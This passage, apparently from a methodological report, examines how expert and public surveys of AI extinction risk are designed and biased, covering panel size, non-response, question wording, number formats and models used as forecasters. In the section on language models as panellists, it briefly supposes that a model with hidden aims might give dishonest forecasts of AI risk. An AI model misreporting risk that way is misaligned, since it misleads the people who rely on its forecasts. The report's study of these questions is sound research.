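Those margins are correct only if panellists' errors are independent. If the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n reduces error as much as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people would. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 30 is equivalent to about 8 independent people, a panel of 339 to about 10, and no panel to more than 10. The 0.1 is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure for extinction forecasts. Even so, after the first few dozen members, it is better to look for people from different backgrounds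 than to recruit more people from similar ones.

The right panel size also depends on how much work the team wants from each person. ESPAI took a median of about 16 minutes, so its $50 payment was generous, at nearly $190 an hour. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for 12 surveys, each with five or six forecasting questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three, which comes to about $227 an hour. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each, for half the fee. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations, which gives people a reason to think carefully about their answers. If all 339 experts answered every survey, their basic fees would total $678,000 a year.

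Even well-paid experts drop out of panels. The number completing LEAP fell by 23% between the first survey and the second, then by only 4% between the second and the third. Drop-out can look like a change of opinion. If 60 members of a 100-person panel say 1% and 40 say 10%, the median is 1%. If 25 of the members who said 1% then leave, the median of the remaining 75 is 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. The team should therefore measure change only among people who answered both times.

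Anonymity matters most to panellists who work for AI companies, some of whom would not want their employer to see a high estimate of the risk. Grace and colleagues promised to anonymise their results. On a small panel, removing names may not be enough, because a description such as "an economist who advises an AI laboratory" could fit only one member. The team can publish the list of members separately from the answers, so readers can judge the panel's expertise without learning who gave which answer.

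Before the first survey, the team should also ask panellists about their employers, shareholdings and research funding. It should then publish the result with and without each group that has a financial interest. Excluding all of these panellists would remove most of the people who have worked with the newest models. If the median falls from 5% to 4% when laboratory staff are left out, their interests can't have had much effect on the result.

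The organisers have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped pay for both ESPAI and LEAP. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any one funder because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while trying to create it. That seems a good answer to the charge of rigging results, but a funder can still influence the evidence by deciding which surveys take place.

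### How much selection moves the estimate

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit for people in their field. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among ESPAI's respondents for a similar outcome.

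| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT general existential-risk experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| ESPAI respondents | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
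| Safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |

Selection probably explains most of the gap between 5% and 25%, because people rarely build a career on preventing a disaster that they consider very unlikely. The 59 also included only those who agreed to let the organisers share their answers. Some of the gap has other causes. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so their answers include nuclear war and engineered pandemics. They also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of AI progress. The survey is good evidence of what people in that field believe, but it would be misleading to report that "AI experts" put the risk at 25%.

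The XPT figures are a cleaner comparison because all four groups answered the same question in the same tournament. The general existential-risk experts' median was more than 12 times the superforecasters'. An organiser could have obtained almost any figure in between by choosing how many people from each group to invite.

Experts who know the safety arguments also tend to give higher estimates. Severin Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. The least worried experts were the least familiar with these ideas. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. But 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic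 risks, so many experts share the concern without knowing this argument for it.

ESPAI shows a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, while those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues also report a far larger contrast, but two of their tables conflict. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject put more than 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, both groups have a median of 5% for that outcome. If 71% of a group answered more than 10%, the group's median can't be 5%, so at least one of the tables appears to be wrong.

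A survey taken at one moment can't show whether understanding the arguments makes people worried or whether worried people read more about the risk. Sceptics should take the first possibility seriously. A team could learn more by recording each panellist's estimate before and after they read the same briefing.

### The people who don't reply

Survey results will overstate how many researchers are worried about extinction if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of ESPAI's respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose a team invites 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,500 are worried by that measure, and that 24% of the worried researchers reply but only 12% of the others. The team would receive 600 replies from worried researchers and 900 from the others, a response rate of 15%. The worried share would then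 be 40% among respondents, which is within ESPAI's range, but 25% among everyone invited.

If 40% of respondents are worried, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.667. To correct for worried people replying more often, we divide these odds by how many times as often they reply. If they reply twice as often as others, the corrected odds are 0.333, which is a share of 25%. If they reply three times as often, the odds are 0.222, or a share of 18%. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias of 15 or 22 points, only reduce the margin of error, which is already just 2 points with 2,778 replies. With no assumptions about the 85% who didn't answer, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

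AI Impacts makes a good case that the bias from who chose to respond is small. Most people could not tell from the invitation that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end, and the average question was answered by 96% of the people who saw it. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

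The strongest evidence that committed safety campaigners didn't produce the headline figure comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%, and people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have answered a survey out of strong feelings about it.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were less likely to reply than average. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice that of Europeans and North Americans, so the low response rate from Asia would have made the overall result too low.

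Some researchers refuse to take part because they dislike the whole subject. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be about 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If they all put the risk near zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 40% to about 37%. The median would stay at 5%, because roughly the 45th percentile of the published answers is also 5%.

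The comparison by amount of thought is limited because it includes only people who replied. Even among researchers who had rarely considered the issue, those who found AI progress exciting or alarming may have been readier to answer the survey than those who found such talk silly. Employers and citation counts don't reveal that difference either, since two professors with identical careers can hold opposite views.

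A median of 5% is also hard to shift, because people like round numbers. In a sample of 100, 30 people might answer below 5%, 25 exactly 5% and 45 above it. In another sample, the split might be 48, 25 and 27. Both medians are 5%, although the second group is clearly less worried. So AI Impacts has good grounds for saying that enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median, but weaker grounds for saying the same about the 38% to 51% of respondents who gave 10% or more.

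A follow-up would test more directly whether non-respondents hold different views. The team could pick 100 of them at random, offer each $500 to answer one question by phone, and compare their answers with those of the respondents. This would cost up to $50,000, about half of what AI Impacts says it paid respondents. It would work only if most of the 100 agreed, but a well-paid two-minute call is much easier to accept than another long survey.

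### Language models as panel members

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

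The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 6%, three times the 2% that LEAP's experts had given a few months earlier. For 2030 the two panels were much closer, at 0.47% and 0.3%. For 2100 the figures were 12.3% and 5%.

| Catastrophe by 2050 | Four models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 6% | 2% |
| From any cause | 8.5% | 4.2% |
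| Difference | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |

Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the last row suggests that the models' and experts' estimates are roughly the same for dangers other than AI, and that nearly all of the difference between them comes from their estimates of AI risk.

The clearest advantage of using models is speed. The institute published its first results the day after collecting them and reruns the forecasts every week, whereas LEAP's ninth survey was open for three weeks. Models can also forecast dozens of outcomes at several dates, while a human panel loses patience after a handful. In July 2026, one model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is some evidence of skill. But success on short-run questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2050, for models or for people.

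Four models are also a very small panel. Their forecasts for 2050 ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so neither of those can be below 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, with Opus 5 well below them. The agreement among those three may be weak evidence, because the one-per-family rule still allowed two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four learned from much of the same text. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters.

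The models may also have access to human panels' forecasts, since LEAP's and ESPAI's results are on the web, along with many individual guesses. If a model gives half the weight to LEAP's median and half to its own reasoning, a team that averages the model's forecast with LEAP's gives the LEAP experts 75% of the weight while believing it gives them 50%. The gap between 6% and 2% suggests that the models were not just copying LEAP, though they may have drawn on more pessimistic sources. A team could check part of this using the lists of sources, and could also run the models without web access, but it can't remove whatever they absorbed in training.

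A model asked about AI catastrophe also has to assess systems like itself, including successors that the same company will build, a difficulty with no close parallel among human experts. The company's training choices could unintentionally make the model's forecasts more soothing or more alarming. If a model had hidden aims that conflicted with ours, its forecast of the risk from such models would be worthless. In the present results, the models gave higher estimates than the experts did, so there is no sign that they played down the danger, but their estimates could still be dishonest or inaccurate.

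Some teams use models to imitate a whole panel. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes an artificial panel for planning energy policy. By editing the prompt, the organiser can change the number and specialities of the "experts". The organiser can also steer the panel towards a chosen storyline. This is useful for exploring how industry lobbyists and campaigners might see a problem differently. It is a serious weakness when estimating a probability, because an organiser who dislikes the answer can generate a new panel in seconds without disclosing it. Sarma and colleagues mention a more modest use, called Real-Time AI Delphi, in which models help human experts reach consensus, which might shorten studies and reduce drop-out.

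The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls automated forecasting a "supplement to human elicitation", which seems the right role for now. A team that uses models should fix the list of models and the prompts in advance, publish both, and report the models' forecasts beside the human ones without including them in the panel's combined forecast.

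## Testing the questions and the briefing materials

Even well-chosen experts can misread a question, and the people who wrote it have trouble noticing because they know what they meant. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the use of AI in school classrooms from the analysis of LEAP's third survey because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. An unnoticed misreading does more damage because the team publishes the result.

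### From first draft to frozen text

Expert review is the cheapest test and comes first. A few specialists who did not help draft the definitions read them and look for cases that even a clairvoyant could not resolve. An AI researcher might point out that nobody outside a company could run a 100-task test on its secret system. Reviewers are good at finding factual errors and loopholes, but they read slowly and know the study's purpose, so they are a poor guide to how a busy panellist will interpret the question.

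In a think-aloud interview, a test respondent reads each question aloud, explains in their own words what it means and talks through their answer. The interviewer listens and doesn't help. AI Impacts tested questions for ESPAI this way. ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents are supposed to "think feasibility, not adoption". If a test respondent says they picked a late date because companies are slow to replace their staff, the interviewer learns that they missed that instruction, which the interviewer couldn't tell from the date alone.

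A handful of interviews will find common misreadings but may miss rarer ones. If 30% of people would misread a question, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight interviewees will misread it. If 10% would, the chance is 57%.

Interviews also can't show how a different wording would have changed the answers. ESPAI respondents gave dates 69 years apart depending on whether the question was about machines doing all "tasks" or all "occupations", as Bouchard (2025) notes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Each wording seems clear on its own, so someone who saw only one would have had little reason to object. To find such effects, a team has to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups.

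In the pilot, perhaps 30 to 50 people like those on the panel complete the whole survey on screen. The team records how long each page takes, where people give up and how they answer a few comprehension checks. An unusually slow page may contain a confusing question, and very fast answers suggest that people didn't read the page. Speed alone can mislead, because some LEAP panellists finish quickly after skipping questions on which they have inside information. Murphy and colleagues therefore excluded people from LEAP only if they averaged under 15 minutes per survey and also wrote explanations averaging under 10 words. Two experts and 35 members of the public met both conditions. Comprehension checks are still needed to catch people who think hard but misunderstand the question.

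The team then does a dry run of its whole analysis on the pilot data, from the error checks to drafting the summary. LEAP's organisers check, for example, that each forecast is a possible value and that nobody's 25th percentile is higher than their median. They had to adjust or exclude less than 1% of forecasts. These checks find typing errors and software faults, but not a misreading that produces a plausible number. Drafting the summary can expose such a misreading, because the team can check whether its headline sentence matches the question.

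The team then freezes the text, the scoring rule and the analysis code, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the first answers. Any remaining faults stay in. LEAP's organisers repeat some questions every year and can correct them between rounds, but it's then hard to tell whether answers changed because of the new wording or because experts changed their minds. In spring 2026 they repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. A change in wording could easily produce a shift that small.

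### Briefing materials

Panellists start with different knowledge. An economist may not know what current models can do, and an AI researcher may not know how governments have handled other dangerous technologies. A briefing for an ASI study should give the definitions, the state of the technology on a stated date, any relevant historical rates and the main arguments on each side.

The facts in the briefing materials need as much checking as the questions. LEAP's organisers asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told panellists that the current figure was 2%. That figure came from an early version of a study, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%, from a later version. The median forecast was 18%, which is nine times the figure panellists were given but only about four times the newer one. If the experts forecast by multiplying the current figure, the newer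 one would have led them to about 37%, but if they estimated the 2030 share directly, it would have made no difference.

In another LEAP briefing, a table of blue-collar jobs gave a 2024 total of 4.53 million, but its rows add up to 4.18 million. The wrong total implies that these jobs grew by 11% in a year, while the text below the table correctly gives 2.67%. Someone probably copied the total from the white-collar table, where the same figure appears. A reviewer could have quickly found the mistake by adding up the rows.

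Balancing the arguments is harder because when one person writes both sides, the side they disagree with usually comes out weaker, even at equal length. It is better to have a sceptic write the sceptical case and a worried researcher write the other, with the same word limit, and to let each correct factual errors in the other's text. Half the panel can read the sceptical case first, and half can read the other case first. In the pilot, the team can ask readers to guess what the organisers believe. If most guess the same view, the briefing probably leans towards it.

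Example numbers can pull answers towards them. If the instructions explain percentages with "for example, 10%", some panellists will start from 10% and adjust. Examples of very rare events can lower estimates. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which estimates of extinction risk were several hundred thousand times lower when people answered in odds and saw examples such as lightning strikes. A team that needs examples should take them from unrelated subjects and spread them over the whole scale.

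Descriptions of the future can also act as anchors. A detailed story of an AI takeover makes the event easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events more likely. Labels matter too, because experts may take the scenario labelled mildest to be the least that could happen.

Long questions also cause errors. One question in LEAP's first survey, about three scenarios for AI progress, ran to three and a half pages, or roughly 1,200 words, which takes about five minutes to read. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes per question, which would leave two minutes to think, choose the numbers and write an explanation. Careful definitions close loopholes, but some readers of a text this long will forget what they were asked to forecast.

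### The three-scenario question

The three scenarios described what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" one, it can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the "rapid" one, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and it can do years of research in days, weeks or months.

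LEAP's organisers then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as "best matching" the progress made by the end of 2030. They plan to settle the question by polling the panel that December. On average, experts answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one.

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. A footnote described the answers as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Bouchard flagged a problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal then showed that the team had mixed up three questions.

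| Question | Where it appeared | What an answer of 23% means |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress by 2030? | The report's main text | AI has a 23% chance of advancing that fast |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote, as titotal reads it | "Rapid" has a 23% chance of winning the vote |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey | "Rapid" will get 23% of the votes |

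Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress isn't. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases in which the panel is wrong. If the panel has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the answer is 28%, which is still too high. The error can be much larger in the other direction. An expert who trusts the panel to the extent of 90% and 20%, and who gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning, must believe that rapid progress is only about 4% likely, because (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.043.

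The percentage of votes is different again. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 would if it weren't. An expert who puts rapid progress at 23% should therefore expect an average of 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 votes, which is about 21, or 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 35%, apparently because of rounding.) The expert doesn't think 21 votes is likely, since the count will be either 49 or 13. But LEAP's organisers score these forecasts by squared error, which makes the average, 21, the best answer. The best answer under absolute error would be 13, and few people will work this out in the middle of a survey.

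Readers can safely treat the 23% as the probability of rapid progress only if experts expected the panel to be unanimous and correct. "Rapid" would then get either all of the votes or none, so its average share would equal its probability.

Respondents had good reason to be confused. Their instructions were to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which is different from forecasting a vote. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later admitted he had thought the question was about how likely each scenario was to win the most votes.

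A pilot could have distinguished the three readings with one comprehension check: "Carla is certain that progress won't be rapid, and equally certain that 60% of panellists will say it was. What should Carla enter for 'rapid'?" The right answer is 60. Someone who answers 0 is thinking about the chance of rapid progress, and someone who answers 100 is thinking about which scenario will get the most votes.

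### "Best matching" and the slow scenario

Bouchard made two further objections, which would apply even if the organisers had asked for probabilities directly. One was that the report sometimes left out the words "best matching". The world could be closest to the rapid scenario without reaching it. For example, if AI outperformed every software engineer but no robot could fix a leaking tap, many panellists would choose "rapid" even though part of the scenario had not come true. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, agreed and promised to restore the words.

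The other objection was that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes songs as good as a major label's and robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand, and noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. No scenario described AI progress stalling. Panellists who expected a stall could choose "slow" as the nearest match, but the set of scenarios may have led others to treat "slow" as the minimum.

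Murphy replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. Bouchard's estimate has also held up poorly for software. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, so completing half of all eight-hour jobs no longer looks so demanding. The objection to the design holds whoever was right, because two panellists' answers aren't comparable if one thinks the slow scenario describes the present and the other thinks it is close to artificial general intelligence. Interviews should have revealed that disagreement.

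Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers were evidence against a large wording effect. If respondents had thought the slow scenario required a great deal, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard replied that if the scenario had received 95%, people could have taken that as proof that the wording hadn't misled respondents. Bouchard is right that results from a single version of the question can't settle whether the wording had a large effect.

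The descriptions also matter for risk estimates, because the Forecasting Research Institute attached progress scenarios to many of the questions in LEAP's ninth survey. If panellists interpret "rapid progress" differently, they are estimating the risk of catastrophe under different conditions.

### The institute's defence and correction

The institute's main defence was that it needs questions it can score. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but a panel vote will have a definite result, so the organisers can reward accurate forecasts of it. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that the panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's. Even if one panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to know what that panellist thinks the others will say.

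titotal accepted the need for some scorable questions but doubted that one question could separate Bob's views from his opinion of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who gives rapid progress an even chance and trusts the panel completely. It could also come from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

Murphy also defended the short list of scenarios, arguing that more would have lengthened the survey and that tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, which might have reduced the disagreement about the slow scenario, but left it out partly to limit the survey's length. Limiting length is reasonable in general, but the question was already three and a half pages long, and a one-line reminder at the end of what to forecast would have added almost nothing to it.

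Finally, Karger argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it didn't undermine the report as a whole. But only two to five of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and the institute had cited this result twice when it announced the report. Readers who wanted to know how soon experts expect very powerful AI were likely to look at that result first.

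The institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that experts expected, on average, 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". This wording matches the question, but the correction can't show which question each respondent thought they were answering.

titotal proposed asking three things separately:

- What probability do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice?
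- If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (The same for the other two scenarios.)

The first gives the expert's own belief, which is what most readers want, and the second can be scored. titotal says the third can also be scored, but someone would have to decide whether progress had been rapid, which was the original difficulty. A team short of space could drop the third.

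LEAP's spring 2026 question on artificial general intelligence was clearer because it asked for the probability of a majority vote rather than a share of the votes.

### A test plan for an ASI question

The extinction question that came out of the clairvoyance test sets a threshold of 5,000 survivors before 2101. It also requires involvement within the previous year by an AI that beats the best specialists on at least 95 of 100 listed tasks. To test this question, the team could interview eight people from the fields it plans to recruit from. Each would give a probability while thinking aloud, then answer these questions.

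| Ask the test respondent | Replies that count against the wording |
|---|---|
| "In your own words, what did you give a probability for?" | They leave out the AI or the date, or describe a milder disaster |
| "In 2090 a virus kills all but 3,000 people. Six months earlier, an AI that beats specialists on 97 of the tasks designed it. Does that count?" | "No" or "I can't tell" |
| "What if that AI beats specialists on only 80 of the tasks?" | "Yes" or "I can't tell" |
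| "An AI takes permanent control of every government, but nobody dies. Does that count?" | "Yes" or "I can't tell" |
| "Does your figure allow for the chance that nobody builds such an AI in time?" | "No, I assumed that someone would" |
| "Is this your own view, or what you expect other experts to say?" | "What other experts would say" |
| "What in the briefing affected your answer most?" | They mention an example number |

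If two replies show that people misread the same question, the team should rewrite it, or rewrite the briefing if that caused the misreading. One such reply is enough if the misreading would change the answer greatly. For example, if someone thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving but answers as though it were certain to arrive, the team will publish twice the risk that this person believes in.

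The team should test each rewrite on new people, because the first eight know what the question is supposed to mean. If 30% of people misread an item, a round of eight interviews has only about a three-in-four chance of producing two or more bad replies. The pilot should therefore include the same items as multiple-choice checks. A reasonable rule is to rewrite a question if more than one person in ten gets its check wrong. The team should write down these thresholds before the first interview, because it is tempting to blame a wrong answer on a careless reader.

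## How wording and number format change the answers

The format in which people must give their numbers can greatly change their answers, even when everyone understands the question. The largest known effect of this kind on extinction estimates comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT.

### Percentages against odds

The 912 people in the survey were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the tournament. When the institute asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave the same group ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and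 asked them to answer by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means an expected loss of about 270.

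A few extreme answers can't explain this, because the institute reported medians, so at least half of its respondents must have put extinction at 1 in 15 million or lower. Outliers can matter in other experiments. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed studies in which people judged an outcome less likely after seeing the low probability of each route to it, and found that a small group with extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

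The institute changed the number format and added the examples at the same time. It also asked people a question they had already answered, which some may have taken as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A team could separate these effects by randomly assigning new respondents to four groups: percentages alone, percentages with examples (0.0003% for lightning), odds alone, and odds with examples. The team could also test odds with only common events as examples, such as a die landing on five.

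Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the institute has since varied the examples. When it removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. Karger, the institute's research director, thinks they may be badly calibrated or may only mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, the answer depends on the list, because someone who means "rarer than anything here" will answer 1 in 10 million if the list ends with the newborn president and 1 in 300,000 if it ends with lightning.

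### Why the format might matter

Most percentages people see in daily life, such as the chance of rain, lie between 1 and 99. Someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely but not impossible may pick a number that looks small on that scale, such as 1% or 5%, without working anything out. People see odds mostly for lotteries and freak accidents, where 1 in 20 would look enormous. The same person might call a risk low when it is written as 0.1% but high when it is written as 1 in 1,000.

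Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan told a New York Times journalist that an optimist had to lean towards a low risk of extinction from AI, and then put it at about 15%. In a US survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. We would expect a cluster at 1% if many people treat it as the smallest number available, though some respondents may mean exactly 1%.

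Ordinary mistakes also push small estimates up, because nobody can answer below zero. If nine people answer 0.1% and a tenth misjudges the scale and answers 10%, the mean is about 1.1%, or 11 times what the other nine believe, while the median stays at 0.1%.

Asking the question may itself raise the estimate. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) calls this a "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting. It would affect odds as well as percentages.

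Examples can lower people's answers, but they can also give them useful information. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, for the chance that a given person in the US would die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000, so the example raised the estimate at least 14-fold and made it much more accurate. This is only one person's answer to one question. It also helped that lightning and stings are similar kinds of accident, whereas it's hard to see how anyone could reason from lightning to superintelligence.

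### Experts and superforecasters

The format plausibly affects the answers of the XPT's experts and superforecasters less than the public's, because most of the experts had views on extinction before they joined and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. However, in September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the reference examples on either group.

A much smaller effect could still matter. Suppose odds and examples lowered the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. The experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, so the experts would be the less worried group.

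There is some indirect evidence that panellists will give answers below 1%. The superforecasters' figure was 0.38%, and in LEAP's ninth survey the Forecasting Research Institute reported an expert median of 0.08% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress. People who thought only in whole percentages couldn't have produced that median. But the same experts were also forecasting 2050 and 2100, and someone who gives 2% for 2100 needs a smaller number for 2030. A panellist asked about only one date doesn't have that reason to go lower.

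Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models one of ESPAI's extinction questions and asked for a number between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as they needed. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Allowing decimals didn't lead to tiny probabilities. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may partly be repeating numbers that people first gave as percentages. Kauk used a single prompt. Asking the same models for odds would be inexpensive and would show whether the format changes even an answer they have probably seen in training.

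### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI researchers are susceptible to format effects. For every milestone in ESPAI, half of the respondents give the probability that AI will reach it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half give the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both groups are describing points on the same curve, which shows the probability that AI has reached the milestone by each date. Someone who thinks the probability will reach 50% in 2043 should therefore answer 50% when asked about 2043.

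*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the question format affected answers to every prediction question in the first ESPAI, in 2016, and also affected answers in the pilots. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, in 2057. People who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averages the curves.

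One possible explanation is that a list of dates running to 50 years makes a long wait seem normal, while people who fill in the years themselves can choose a shorter range. People may also avoid probabilities close to 100%, which would stretch the fitted curve towards later dates.

Some evidence favours fixing the probabilities and asking people for the values. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate. In one format, people divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated at 0.58 with their accuracy in the fifth when the probabilities were fixed, but only at 0.26 when the values were. The fixed-probability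 format is therefore better at identifying people who consistently forecast well. That doesn't prove that it makes forecasts more accurate, and the two formats used different scoring formulas, which may account for some of the gap. The fixed-probability format also confused some people, who gave values that went down as the probabilities went up.

A fixed-probability question in a study of ASI might be "By what year will the chance that AI has caused human extinction reach 1%?", with "never" allowed as an answer. This format lets people answer in years, which are easier to picture than small probabilities. It also helps check whether their answers are consistent, because someone who answers 2150 can't consistently give a 5% chance of extinction by 2100.

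### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI's forecasts differ more between its questions on "all tasks" and "all occupations" than between its number formats. In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered the tasks question gave a 50% date of 2047, while the 774 who answered the occupations question gave 2116, 69 years later. The occupations date was also later in 2016 (2136, compared with 2061 for tasks) and in 2022 (2164, compared with 2060).

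An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But the questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations. Also, only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. A team could find out more by dropping the earlier questions for a random half of the occupations group.

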